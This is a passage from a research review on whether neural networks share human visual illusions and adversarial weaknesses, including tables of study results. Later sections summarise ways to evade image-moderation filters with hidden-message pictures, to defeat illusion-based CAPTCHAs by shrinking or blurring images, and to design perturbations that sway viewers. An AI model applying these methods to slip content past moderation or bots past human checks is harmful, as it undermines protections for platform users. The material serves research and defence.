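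In a study with 346 participants, none of the six attacks passed. The least noticeable one averaged −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real pictures. Participants rated whether a picture looked altered and did not say what it showed. A lizard with unnatural red patches, for example, looks edited but is still clearly a lizard. The ratings therefore don't make the attacked pictures invalid in the sense Bartoldson and colleagues use.

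Fazlija and colleagues also tried replacing people with GPT-4o, a later model from the same family as the fourth rater in the CIFAR-10 study. It recognised about 90% of the altered pictures from four of the attacks, but only 29% of those from the attack that people found hardest to notice. Newer models may do better, but it is still odd to use a model to judge where models and people differ.

The same safeguards would work for labels. Having ten screened strangers label each of the 2,629 failures would produce 26,290 judgements, fewer than the 34,600 ratings Fazlija and colleagues collected. Other participants could label the unperturbed versions to identify pictures that were already unclear, and a "cannot tell" button would separate ambiguous images from lucky guesses. A fair test would also need to cover the model's successes, using perturbations chosen to change what people see.

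## Do networks see the illusions that people see?

Classic illusions avoid most of the dispute over labels, because researchers can measure the right answer with a ruler or a light meter. They are also the best-documented errors in human vision. If human-like perception brings human weaknesses with it, networks that perceive like people should make these errors too.

A network can't describe what it sees, so experimenters look for illusions in its output or internal responses. They check whether the output or responses differ from the physical facts in the same direction as people's reports, and ideally by a similar amount. An illusion that passes this check is a shared weakness, even though nobody optimised the image to fool the network.

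### Why a good guess can produce an illusion

Many scenes can produce the same image. A grey patch could be white paper in shadow or dark paper in bright light. A visual system therefore has to combine the evidence in the image with a prior, which is an expectation about what scenes are usually like. Using a prior makes the system's guesses better on average but causes errors when a scene is unusual.

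Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that most objects in view are still or slow, so that their speeds average 0 with a standard deviation of 4 metres per second. The viewer's measurement of a speed also contains random error, which is larger in poor visibility. If both vary along a bell curve, the best estimate is

estimate = w × measurement, where w = 4² / (4² + measurement error²)

| Visibility | Typical measurement error | Weight w | Average estimate for an object at 8 m/s | Typical error of the estimate over all objects |
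|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | 0.94 | 7.5 | 0.97 |
| Dusk | 2 | 0.80 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Fog | 4 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

In fog, the viewer sees this object moving at half its real speed. But the prior reduces the typical error over all objects to 2.8, from 4 with the measurement alone. Removing the illusion would therefore make the viewer worse at judging speed in general.

Experience can also push estimates away from common values. Benjamin, Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *Shared visual illusions between humans and artificial neural networks*, attribute this to uneven precision. Horizontal and vertical edges are the most common in natural scenes, and people notice small tilts away from them more easily than small tilts away from a diagonal. Suppose the brain's response to a line is the square root of its tilt from horizontal, so the response changes fastest near horizontal. A tilt of 9° gives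 a response of 3. If noise changes this to 2 or 4 equally often, the brain estimates the tilt as 4° or 16°. The average estimate is 10°, which is 1° further from horizontal than the actual line.

The same reasoning applies to angles between lines. Small angles are common in typical scenes, and people see them as wider than they are. In the Zöllner illusion, short slanted strokes cross a set of parallel lines, and the lines seem to tilt away from the strokes.

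An illusion can be useful. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mach bands, the illusory light and dark lines people see where two shades meet, help radiologists notice faint boundaries between tissues. Scientific American's *What Does an AI Do When It Sees an Optical Illusion?*, however, gives radiology as a case where a model should ideally not share human visual errors. These views are compatible because exaggerated contrast helps a person who would otherwise miss the boundary, but a program that reads exact pixel values may not need the help.

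### Brightness and colour

If illusions come from adapting to natural images, a network trained on photographs might develop them without any data from people. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018) trained one small network to remove random noise from photographs, another to remove blur, and a third to correct the colour cast of the lighting.

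Each of these networks outputs a picture, which makes an illusion easy to measure. The experimenters put in a figure containing identical grey targets and checked whether the targets still had the same value in the output. In the luminance gradient illusion, for example, grey circles lie on a background that fades from dark to light, and people see the circles on the dark side as lighter. In the Dungeon illusion, the surroundings instead pull the targets' apparent shade toward their own. The Chevreul illusion consists of uniform grey bands that seem to have darker and lighter lines along their borders. For greyscale figures, the results were:

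| Illusion | Noise removal | Colour correction | Blur removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dungeon | As in people | Opposite | Opposite |
| Hong–Shevell (rings) | As in people | As in people | As in people |
| White (bars on stripes) | As in people, weak | As in people | As in people |
| Luminance gradient | As in people, weak | As in people | As in people |
| Chevreul | No match | No match | As in people |

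The networks erred in the same direction as people in 11 of the 15 cases. Gomez-Villa and his co-authors did not compare the size of the networks' errors with measurements from people.

It makes sense that only the blur-removing network reproduced the Chevreul illusion. A simple way to sharpen an image is to add to each pixel half of its difference from the average of its two neighbours. On a blurred edge with values 0.40, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60, this changes the middle two to about 0.44 and 0.56, which makes the edge steeper, as intended. But on an already sharp edge, with 0.4 on one side and 0.6 on the other, it produces 0.35 and 0.65 at the border, which are the dark and light lines that people see.

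The match also depended on the network's design and on how fine the pattern was. In people, these illusions generally get stronger as the pattern gets finer. Consistent with this, the noise-removing network lost the greyscale Dungeon illusion when the targets were 8 pixels wide or more, but the effect also weakened when the pattern became finer than in the main test. Most versions of a deeper network with residual connections, which let signals skip layers, lost both illusions tested in greyscale. *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) finds that such networks respond to contrast much as people do, but cautions that their response to illusions may still differ significantly from people's.

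### Tilted lines

The networks that clean up photographs are not classifiers. Benjamin and his co-authors tested AlexNet and VGG16, two networks trained to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs. To find out how precisely the early layers represent tilt, they calculated the Fisher information:

J(θ) = ‖∂f/∂θ‖²

Here θ is the tilt of a striped pattern and f is the list of the layer's responses, so J is large where a small rotation changes the responses a lot. In AlexNet, J was highest near horizontal and vertical, and it followed how often each tilt occurs in natural images.

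The experimenters then trained a small extra network, called a decoder, to read the tilt from AlexNet's responses. It judged tilts to be farther from the nearest horizontal or vertical than they were, and more so for noisier patterns, as people do. They trained another decoder to read the local direction of lines from VGG16, using tens of thousands of drawings of crossed lines, and tested it on the Zöllner illusion and on the Hering illusion, in which straight lines appear to bend. Its errors were in the same direction as people's, but the experimenters did not compare the sizes of the errors. Some of the bias may have come from the decoder, since VGG16 was never trained to report the direction of a line.

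In *Brain-like illusion produced by Skye's Oblique Grating in deep neural networks* (2024), Zhang, Yoshida and Li first measured how strongly an illusion affects people. They then trained networks to tell horizontal bars from tilted ones and tested them on horizontal bars that look tilted to people to different degrees. The networks showed human-like illusions. Comparing the strength of the illusion is a better test than checking only whether networks err in the same direction as people, because a network with the human bias should err most on the figures that mislead people most.

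The tilt illusion would allow a stricter comparison. A striped patch seems to rotate away from the stripes surrounding it when the two differ by about 20°, and toward them when they differ by 70° to 80°. A network would have to reproduce this reversal to match people. *MindSet* (2024), a set of tests for networks based on psychology experiments, proposes using a decoder to measure the illusion. It also cites a recurrent network that developed a tilt illusion after being trained to find contours. Some researchers therefore regard the illusion as a useful feature of a system that has to find contours, rather than a fault.

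### The scintillating grid

In the scintillating grid, white disks sit where grey bars cross on a black background, and people see dark smudges flickering inside the disks. Sun and Dekel (2021), in *ImageNet-trained deep neural networks exhibit illusion-like response to the Scintillating grid*, reasoned that if a network has this illusion, its response to white disks should be closer to its response to black disks than to its response to grey ones.

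The experimenters darkened the disks from white to black in 20 steps. At each step, they added up the differences between VGG-19's final-layer responses to the new image and its responses to the original. Without an illusion, the total should keep rising as the disks get darker. With the scintillating grid, it peaked when the disks' brightness was 0.45, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and then fell. The fall was smaller when the bars were wavy or the disks were larger, both of which weaken the illusion in people. When the experimenters removed the bars, the total did not fall on average.

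The preprint, Sun and Dekel's *ImageNet-trained deep neural network exhibits illusion-like response to the Scintillating Grid* (2019), ran the comparison from black disks instead and found the peak at 0.55. In an earlier experiment with eight people, the illusion began at about 0.60. The onset is therefore similar, but we can infer little from this about the strength of the illusion. The only new human ratings in the 2021 article came from its two authors.

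The position of the peak suggests a simpler explanation. The bars have a brightness of 0.5, so disks of about that shade nearly disappear into them. The image may then differ most from one with white disks simply because its disks are hard to see. Sun and Dekel drew a thin, lighter border around each disk to keep it visible. Wavy bars also cross the disks but had less effect, which favours the illusion as the explanation. Repeating the test with bars in several greys would show whether the peak moves with the bars' brightness.

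Even if VGG-19 has the illusion, the cause may be different from the cause in people. The effect appeared only in the network's deeper layers, whereas most theories attribute the human illusion to the retina or the primary visual cortex.

### Motion

The rotating snakes illusion is a still picture of coloured rings that seem to turn. *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction* (Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues, 2018) tested it on PredNet, a network that learns to predict the next frame of a video. PredNet's design follows predictive coding, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its input and passes on only the errors.

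The team trained PredNet on videos from cameras worn on visitors' caps at Disney World. They gave it 20 identical copies of the still picture and measured the movement between the next two frames it predicted. After about 400,000 training frames, the rings in the predicted frames rotated in the direction that people see. Rings with the same colours and shapes, arranged so that they look still to people, produced hardly any rotation. The team did not compare the speed of the predicted rotation with the speed people perceive. In *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images* (2022), Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues extended the test to 1,500 images and found that the networks clearly separated a group of illusory images from the rest.

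The result depended on chance. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, reproduced it with a network that Watanabe's team had trained, then trained ten more from different random starting weights. Four of the ten predicted rotation in the direction people see, one predicted the opposite direction, and five predicted either weak motion or no rotation. None of these networks predicted rotation for a greyscale version of the illusion, which people do see rotating, and neither did ten more networks trained on greyscale video.

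People also differ from one another. In a 1979 study of a related pattern, 41% of participants saw no motion, motion in the opposite direction to what most people saw, or motion that kept changing direction. But the ten networks showed no consistency in which images produced motion or in the direction of that motion, even though they had all trained on the same videos.

In these experiments, the networks that predicted videos better tended to predict slightly less illusory motion, though only 11 networks were tested. The results do not support the idea that this illusion is an unavoidable side effect of good prediction. The illusion may not even require learning. *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity* (Bach and Atala-Gérard, 2020) reproduces it with an array of simple motion detectors whose output levels off for strong signals. The model has no adjustable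 parameters, and it also predicts the weak reversed motion that people see at certain shades of grey.

*Video DNNs do not see motion illusions* (Maechler and Soni, 2025) found no human-like effect of the double-drift illusion in video networks. In this illusion, a small striped patch moves across the screen while its stripes drift at right angles to its path. People who see it from the corner of the eye perceive the patch moving in a direction between its actual path and the drift of its stripes. The researchers tested the networks with pairs of stimuli that move alike but look different to people, and pairs that look alike but move differently. A network with the illusion should respond similarly to stimuli that look alike to people, at least in its later layers.

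All the video networks tested grouped the stimuli by their physical motion instead. The networks' responses resembled activity in early visual areas of the human brain, so a network can match the brain overall without showing the illusion. The published abstract gives detailed results for only one network, a transformer trained to recognise human actions.

The difference could come from uncertainty. People have the double-drift illusion only in peripheral vision, where they are unsure of the patch's position, and according to a leading account, they combine position and motion in the best way available. In the table of speeds above, the prior has almost no effect when the measurement is exact. A network that receives every pixel exactly may likewise gain little from combining position and motion. Maechler and Soni blurred each frame more with distance from a simulated point of gaze, and it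 made no difference. But a network can still locate the centre of a blurred patch precisely, so blur may not create the kind of uncertainty that people have.

### Image generators

Programs that generate pictures have to learn what pictures usually look like, so they may be prone to illusions that come from expectations. Many are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from photographs. When a picture is typical of the training data, the model usually removes the noise with little error.

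A diffusion model can also work as a classifier. A program adds noise to a picture and has the model remove it several times, each time with a different caption, such as "a photo of a cat". The caption that gives the smallest error becomes the label. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2024) compared these classifiers with people. Google's Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, slightly above the human figure, and the generative classifiers matched people's error patterns better than earlier models. The researchers also reported that generators can interpret some illusions. For example, they could redraw the duck-rabbit as either animal, in the position where people see it.

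These generators therefore used human-like cues, made human-like errors and interpreted trick pictures as people do, without training on human perceptual judgements. The duck-rabbit result doesn't show that they share a human weakness, though, because the drawing is ambiguous and finding both animals in it is not a mistake.

Brightness illusions are a better test because they have a correct answer. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) reports that Gomez-Villa and colleagues found human-like brightness shifts in diffusion models in 2025. The shifts appeared when the researchers ran the models backwards, from a finished picture toward the noise that would generate it.

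Fukiage's own experiment, published in October 2026, covers 25 openly available image and video generators. It uses the Thatcher effect, in which a face with its eyes and mouth turned upside down looks grotesque, but the change is hard to notice when the whole face is inverted. Fukiage altered 140 portraits in this way and showed each one upright and inverted. People rated how natural the pictures looked, from 1 to 5, and the study used the ratings of 143 of them. For each generator, the corresponding measure was

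change in error = error on the altered picture − error on the original

The subtraction is necessary because the raw error mostly reflects how complicated a picture is, so removing a shadow can lower the error even though it makes the scene physically impossible.

In the best generators, as in people, the alteration had a far stronger effect on upright faces than on inverted ones. Across individual pictures, the change in error correlated with the drop in people's ratings at up to 0.84. A second test used computer-made scenes with inconsistencies in shadows, reflections or lighting that people often fail to notice, and the best correlation was 0.64. When a reflection had slightly the wrong colour, people still found it unnatural, but the generators responded less.

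This evidence of a match is unusually detailed because it compares people and models picture by picture. A plausible reason for the Thatcher result is that upside-down faces are rare in photographs, so neither people nor generators learn their details well. If so, their shared difficulty in detecting that something is wrong with an inverted face comes from their experience of images. The experiment doesn't show that this difficulty would make a classifier choose the wrong label.

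### Seeing an illusion or reciting one

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words, and they have also trained on text that explains the famous illusions. A model may answer that the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure are equal because it has measured them, or because it learned this from articles about the figure. It could also have learned from the same articles that one line looks longer to people, so neither answer shows what the model gets from the picture.

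Early tests didn't show whether models saw the illusions or had read about them. Scientific American describes a study presented in December 2023 in which four open models gave the same answer as people in about 16% of cases on average, and larger models agreed with people more often. In a preprint from March 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4V did as well as people or slightly better on colour, angle and size illusions, but it could also have learned the correct answers from articles about the illusions.

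Researchers can test whether a model has only recognised a famous illusion by altering the figure so that the illusion is gone. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. If an experimenter visibly enlarges one central circle, a person sees that it is bigger, but a model that has only recognised the figure will answer that the two are equal. Ullman (2024) was the first to test models systematically on such altered figures, and the models' answers suggested that they saw illusions where there were none. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, point out that Ullman had no human participants and evaluated only the models' open-ended answers.

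They therefore gave people and models the same multiple-choice questions about 14 illusions. One question asked which circle is bigger, and another asked which one appears bigger. Fifty-two people took part. The table shows how often both answers were correct in 2025, when the models received no worked example:

| | People (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Claude 3.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine illusions | 62.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 |
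| Altered figures with a real difference | 100 | 14.3 | 0 |
| The same altered figures without the surrounding shapes | 100 | 52.4 | 11.8 |

For the models, the last two rows include only figures whose genuine version they had answered correctly. On the genuine illusions, GPT-4o's answers seemed to show a better understanding of human vision than people have. On the altered ones, both models usually correctly identified the circle that appears bigger, then added that the two are really the same size.

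The last row shows how the models did with no famous figure to recognise. GPT-4o did much better without the surrounding shapes, so those shapes had probably prompted it to recite a memorised answer. Claude 3.5 did badly with or without them. It may have been poor at judging small differences in simple drawings, or inclined to call similar shapes equal.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 27 illusions and 15 models. They asked every question in two opposite forms, such as "are they the same?" and "are they different?", and counted an answer as correct only if both replies were. These are some of the scores, published in January 2026 for models that came out in 2025:

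| Model | Genuine illusion (%) | Altered illusion (%) | Genuine, shapes removed (%) | Altered, shapes removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5 | 20.9 | 92.1 | 50.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 |

GPT-5 lost 87.3 points when the experimenters altered the illusion, but only 44.3 when they made the same alteration without the misleading shapes. The ratio of the two losses, 1.97, estimates how much the famous figure itself contributed to the failure. GPT-5 kept failing even when the differences were large enough for people to detect them about 95% of the time. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a much smaller model, the ratio was 0.13 because it could hardly detect the differences even in plain drawings.

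Better models were not always less likely to recite. GPT-5's smallest version, GPT-5 Nano, scored 47.4% on altered illusions, ten times GPT-5's score. Newer models may well do better than any of these.

The team also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare the shapes carefully. On size illusions, GPT-5's score on altered figures rose by 64 points, but its score on genuine ones fell by 84. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a switch from memory to visual analysis. If they are right, GPT-5 may have started to see equal circles as unequal, as people do. But a model that merely changed its usual answer from "same" to "different" would produce the same scores. Asking which circle is bigger would help distinguish these explanations, since a model with the human illusion should consistently pick the one that people pick.

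*Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) attributes the failures on altered figures to the training data. Nearly every picture of this kind in the data is a genuine illusion, so the model learns to expect one whenever a picture looks like one. This is a prior that overrides the evidence, like the expectation of slow objects in the fog, but it comes from the pictures people publish rather than from natural scenes. It leads models to report no difference when anyone can see one, which is the opposite of the human error of seeing a difference where there is none. Reciting illusions is therefore a machine-specific weakness, even when it produces answers that sound human.

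Some errors by vision-language models are harder to explain as recitation. Five of them made a human-like mistake on the Watanabe illusion, where a model reciting the known answer would have chosen the top dot. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a computer engineer, showed GPT-4V photographs he had made himself, which could not have been in its training data. One showed sashimi under a blue filter. People still see the fish as pink, and GPT-4V also called it pink. He told Scientific American that this was casual experimentation, not a scientific study. The model may have corrected for the blue light by comparing parts of the picture, or it may have recognised sashimi and given its usual colour. A filtered photograph of an object that comes in many colours would have been a better test.

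### Does human alignment strengthen illusions?

Many illusions develop without any human alignment. Networks trained only to remove noise or name objects have some of them, and so do image generators. *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* (Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) offers a reason. It shows mathematically that gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, tends to make a network more sensitive to common features than to rare ones. This happens even when the network has spare capacity, and whether or not the training images have labels. The explanation of the tilt errors requires this kind of uneven sensitivity.

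Illusions that arise in this way are remaining weaknesses, though making the model more human-like could still strengthen or weaken them.

Training can also import illusions directly. Kubota and colleagues (2021), whose work Yang and colleagues describe, trained convolutional networks on people's judgements of illusions instead of the physical facts. The networks came close to the human answers and in some cases showed a stronger illusion than people do. This shows that a network can learn human errors from human data, as expected when the errors are the training target. It doesn't show that more general kinds of alignment, such as matching neural recordings or similarity judgements, have the same effect.

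None of the illusion studies described here measures the same illusions in a network with and without an alignment step, so none directly tests whether alignment makes networks more prone to human illusions. Comparisons between different models are little help. VGG-19 and ResNet-101 ranked seventh and ninth of 148 models on Brain-Score in July 2021, and Sun and Dekel found in a preprint that the scintillating-grid effect was much weaker in a ResNet than in VGG-19, but two models cannot establish a trend. Larger vision-language models agreed more with people in 2023, but that may only be because they had learned more about illusions.

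Suitable pairs of networks already exist, such as AligNet's students and their original versions. AligNet would probably have little effect on line illusions, because it concerns which whole objects are alike. Fitting a network to the primary visual cortex seems more likely to affect them, since there is evidence that the tilt illusion reflects processing there. A comparison would have to measure each illusion's strength as well as its direction, because the unaligned network may already have a weaker form of the illusion.

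## What do attackers and defenders gain when people and models share weaknesses?

Shared weaknesses hinder some attackers and help others. An attacker who wants viewers to go on seeing the original picture gains nothing from a change that misleads them too, but one who has to get past a human reviewer as well as a model gains a great deal. It also matters whether anyone looks at the picture at all:

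| Situation | What the attacker needs from people | What changes if the model becomes more human-like |
|---|---|---|
| A filter for hateful or violent pictures | Viewers must still see the content | Hiding the content from the filter tends to hide it from viewers |
| A car that reads road signs | Passers-by must not notice the tampering | The changes to the sign have to be larger, so someone may notice |
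| A fully automatic check | Nothing | The changes have to be larger, but nobody sees them |
| A reviewer who checks the model's answers | The reviewer must make the same mistake | One altered picture may mislead both |

### Attacks that have to leave the picture readable

Linsley and colleagues argue that an attack is much less effective when it has to change the features people use. Someone trying to get a violent photograph past a filter wants viewers to see the violence but the filter to miss it. If the filter relies on the same features as viewers, hiding the violence from the filter also hides it from them, which leaves little reason to post the photograph.

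The changes also have to be larger to mislead people. A change of one level per pixel value often defeats an ordinary network, but misleading most people takes a change of about 20 levels. Larger changes are easier to notice, but making them takes little computing time. Gaziv and colleagues perturbed 100 pictures in less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

People don't always notice a visible change, though. A viewer who never saw the original cat may take the altered picture for a slightly odd photograph of a dog. Gaziv and his co-authors asked people which animal they saw, not whether the picture looked altered, so their experiment doesn't show how often people would become suspicious.

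The best evidence that filters should see more like people do comes from pictures that nobody optimised to fool a filter. In a hidden-message picture, the light and dark areas of an ordinary scene form a word or symbol that is easy to see from a distance. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,571 AI-generated pictures that hide slurs or extremist symbols this way. Human annotators saw the message straight away in 1,031 of them and found it in the rest after blurring or shrinking the picture. The best of six moderation classifiers caught 21% of the hidden slurs and 24.5% of the hidden symbols, compared with 70% and 85% when the images showed such messages openly. None of the nine vision-language models caught more than about 10% of the hidden messages.

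Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, closed much of this gap by giving a model seven versions of each picture, including a blurred one, one with stronger contrast, and others that separated the foreground from the background. The model learned which versions to rely on for each picture and reached 93.2% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and harmless pictures). A similar model that saw only the original picture reached 79.5%. The harmless pictures in this test contained hidden digits, and the model wrongly flagged about 9% of them. That rate may not hold for ordinary photographs.

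Here, perceiving the picture more as humans do lets the filter read the hidden slur, which removes a machine-specific weakness without introducing a human perceptual error.

### Pictures that nobody inspects

Linsley and his colleagues' argument depends on there being a person to mislead or alert, but many classifiers sort pictures that no one will look at. Suppose a shop's refund system accepts photographs of damaged goods, and a customer perturbs a picture of an intact cup until the system detects a crack. If the system is human-like, a person would see a crack too. The refund still goes through, and if an employee checks the file later, the picture seems to support the claim.

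In such systems, the only protection left is the size of the change the attacker has to make, which helps only if something else limits how much the attacker can change. For example, a person who tampers with a real object may only be able to add a small sticker, and a system that keeps an earlier copy of a picture can compare it with the new one. The refund system has neither safeguard, so the customer can send a photograph of a different, broken cup, and robustness to perturbations won't help.

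Shared weaknesses have mixed effects when attackers alter road signs. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) mentions physical attacks that make a model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. If the car's model uses the same features as drivers, the attacker has to alter the sign so much that drivers may misread it as well. That makes the tampering easier to discover, but it also endangers human drivers until someone discovers it.

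### When a person checks the model

A reviewer is most useful when the reviewer and the model fail on different pictures. If the model is wrong on a fraction p_M of pictures and the reviewer on a fraction p_H, and r is the correlation between their errors, then both are wrong on a fraction

p_M × p_H + r × √( p_M(1 − p_M) × p_H(1 − p_H) )

If a person and a model each get 5% of pictures wrong and their errors are independent, both fail on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of pictures. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both fail on 0.25% + 0.5 × 4.75%, or about 2.6%, which is more than ten times as often.

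When the two error rates are equal, error consistency (κ) is the same number as this correlation, so published scores can go straight into the formula. The first score below comes from Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, and the next three come from Wolff and colleagues. The last column assumes 5% error throughout:

| Who is paired with a human reviewer | Correlation of errors | Pictures out of 10,000 that both get wrong |
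|---|---|---|
| A model with independent errors | 0 | 25 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.07 | 57 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.28 | 158 |
| The same model, images blurred first | 0.37 | 201 |
| Another person | 0.43 | 229 |
| The invented example above | 0.50 | 263 |

By this estimate, a model that erred exactly as people do would be no better as a second opinion than another person, and a less human-like model of equal accuracy would be much better. The figures are only a rough guide because the experimenters measured κ on distorted pictures or on pictures with conflicting shape and texture, where errors are far more common than 5%, and they did not use the same pictures for every measurement. They also tested people and models separately. A reviewer who sees the model's answer first may accept it, and the reviewer's errors will then coincide with the model's more often than in the table, whichever model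 is used.

However, a rising correlation doesn't prove that the pair has become less safe. ResNet-50 in the table makes 500 errors in 10,000 pictures, and the reviewer shares 57 of them. If a developer removed 300 of the errors that people don't make and added none, the model would make 200 errors, including the same 57. Its error consistency with the reviewer would double, to about 0.14, and the reviewer would miss 28% of the model's errors instead of 11%, but the same 57 pictures would get past both. That number would rise only if the model imported human weaknesses.

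Averages like these describe pictures that nobody selected, but an attacker will look for pictures that fool both people and models. A robust model is a good tool for finding them, because large perturbations designed using one also mislead people. Defenders may not be able to prevent this by keeping an ordinary model. The attacker can still use a robust model to design the pictures, and pictures that mislead people can fool ordinary networks too, as the faces altered to look like monkeys did.

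Because people and robust models find some of the same pictures hard, defenders can use a model to predict where people will make mistakes. In *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024), people sorted animal photographs into 16 categories after seeing each one for 17 milliseconds. A robust ResNet-50's score for the correct category predicted which answers would be right. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, the right one belonged to the picture with the higher score 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is also some evidence that people could foresee which pictures a robust model will find hard. An operator might use a similar score to send hard pictures to a second reviewer, but the score would have to work without knowing the correct category, and reviewers normally look for much longer than 17 milliseconds. The score would also be unreliable on a deliberately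 altered picture, because the attacker would have optimised the picture to change it.

### Designing images for people without testing them on people

Gaziv and his co-authors designed their perturbations without data from human participants. Someone who wants to influence viewers can therefore use a model instead of recruiting people, and produce thousands of tailored pictures.

Three teams have warned that these shared weaknesses could be misused. Elsayed and colleagues suggested in 2018 that someone might try to affect an election by altering a politician's photograph to make them look unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy. Veerabadran and colleagues wrote that an influence too weak to matter for any individual could still be reliable across a population, and that automatic design makes such influence possible on a very large scale. Gaziv's team warned that knowledge of such weaknesses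 could help malicious people disrupt others' perception without their consent.

These teams asked participants to judge object categories, such as which of two pictures looked more like a cat. None of them tested trust, preference or voting. Veerabadran and his co-authors say it is an open question whether the method can target an impression such as trustworthiness, and no later experiment with adversarial perturbations appears to have answered it.

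People would probably not notice such an effect if it existed. Elsayed and Mozer say participants in the paired-picture experiments typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

The smallest perturbations in those experiments moved choices between two copies of the same picture from 50% to about 52%. Real choices usually involve stronger reasons, and the same push then has less effect. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it acts on a vote as strongly as it did on the question about cats, and that people's leanings follow a bell curve:

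| Share who would choose the option anyway | Share after the push | Extra choices per million people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.0% | 20,000 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 9,000 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1,400 |

Even the effect in the last row could decide a close election if every voter saw the picture. But that assumes a lot, since a voter might see only one version, in passing, weeks before the vote.

Campaigns also have simpler alternatives to this method. They can choose an unflattering photograph, or show several versions to small groups online and keep the one that works. A model would be most useful to someone who can't run such tests, or who wants a different picture for every viewer. The large perturbations that reliably change what people see are less suited to this purpose, because viewers would notice if a politician's photograph had been altered to look like an animal.

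A defender does not reduce this risk by refusing to deploy a human-like model, because anyone else can still train or download one. In Gaziv's study, adversarial training took about eight days on four graphics processors, which many organisations could manage.

### Images that help people learn

The same technique can make pictures easier to recognise if the program raises a robust model's score for the correct category instead of lowering it. Talbot and her colleagues tested this with the 17-millisecond animal task. People got 75% of the original photographs right, and 84% with enhancing perturbations of ℓ2 length 20. Three standard tools for improving contrast and lighting had no significant effect, although they changed the pictures more.

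The researchers then used enhanced pictures to teach people unfamiliar categories. Beginners sorted pictures of four moth species, four kinds of skin lesion or two kinds of colon tissue, and learned the correct answer after each attempt. For one group, the early pictures were ones that the model scored as easy, and the program enhanced them with perturbations of up to length 8. The limit halved after each block of 16 pictures while the difficulty rose, and the last two of the eight blocks used unaltered pictures of any difficulty. The final test used only unaltered, randomly chosen pictures:

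| | Ordinary training (% correct) | Enhanced and selected pictures (% correct) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moth species | 47 | 60 | 25 |
| Skin lesions | 38 | 47 | 25 |

On colon tissue, the group's margin over guessing was about a third larger than that of people with ordinary training. Training also took 20% to 23% less time in all three tasks. For moths and skin lesions, enhancement alone gave most of the gain in accuracy, as did showing easier pictures in a random order. Combining enhancement with selection was not significantly more accurate than either.

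Talbot and colleagues advise against using the method to train doctors yet. Strongly enhanced pictures of harmless moles all tended to look like smooth, uniform blobs, which exaggerates a real difference from melanoma but hides how varied harmless moles are. The skin pictures also came mostly from people with pale skin, so a model trained on them may exaggerate the signs of melanoma seen on pale skin. A student who learns from the model's pictures may then pick up its weakness and miss melanoma on darker skin.

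### Puzzles that only people can solve

Websites keep out automated visitors with CAPTCHAs, small puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. These puzzles depend on people and models making different mistakes. *IllusionCAPTCHA* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found that people often made the same mistakes as models on existing CAPTCHAs, and that only 30% of participants solved the image-based ones on the first attempt.

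They therefore built a CAPTCHA from hidden-message pictures. The visitor picks the correct description from four options, one of which is a decoy for models, a long, detailed account of the surface scene. Of 23 people, 20 passed at the first attempt. Random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time, but GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro never passed because they reliably chose the decoy.

Newer models have trouble with such pictures too. In *SMSP*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on characters hidden in realistic scenes. The models read 3% to 5% of the characters correctly, while ten people read 99%. The strongest models of late 2026 came out after this test and may do better.

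A website could not rely on this gap even if they don't. The participants in Tu's study squinted or moved back from the screen, which removes fine detail, and a program can do much the same by blurring or shrinking the picture before the model sees it. Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, raised 11 models from near zero to above 90% just by shrinking the pictures. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ControlTrace*, made a harder test with fainter messages, on which shrinking worked less well. They then trained a small network to reconstruct the hidden pattern. The table gives the percentage of hidden items recognised:

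| Test | Original picture | Shrunk | Blurred and shrunk to several degrees | Reconstructed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 11 models | 0–5 | 91–100 | – | – |
| Tu and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B | 13 | – | 84 | – |
| Liu and colleagues, outlines, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6 | 19 | 33 | 60 |
| Liu and colleagues, words, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3 | 54 | 63 | 62 |

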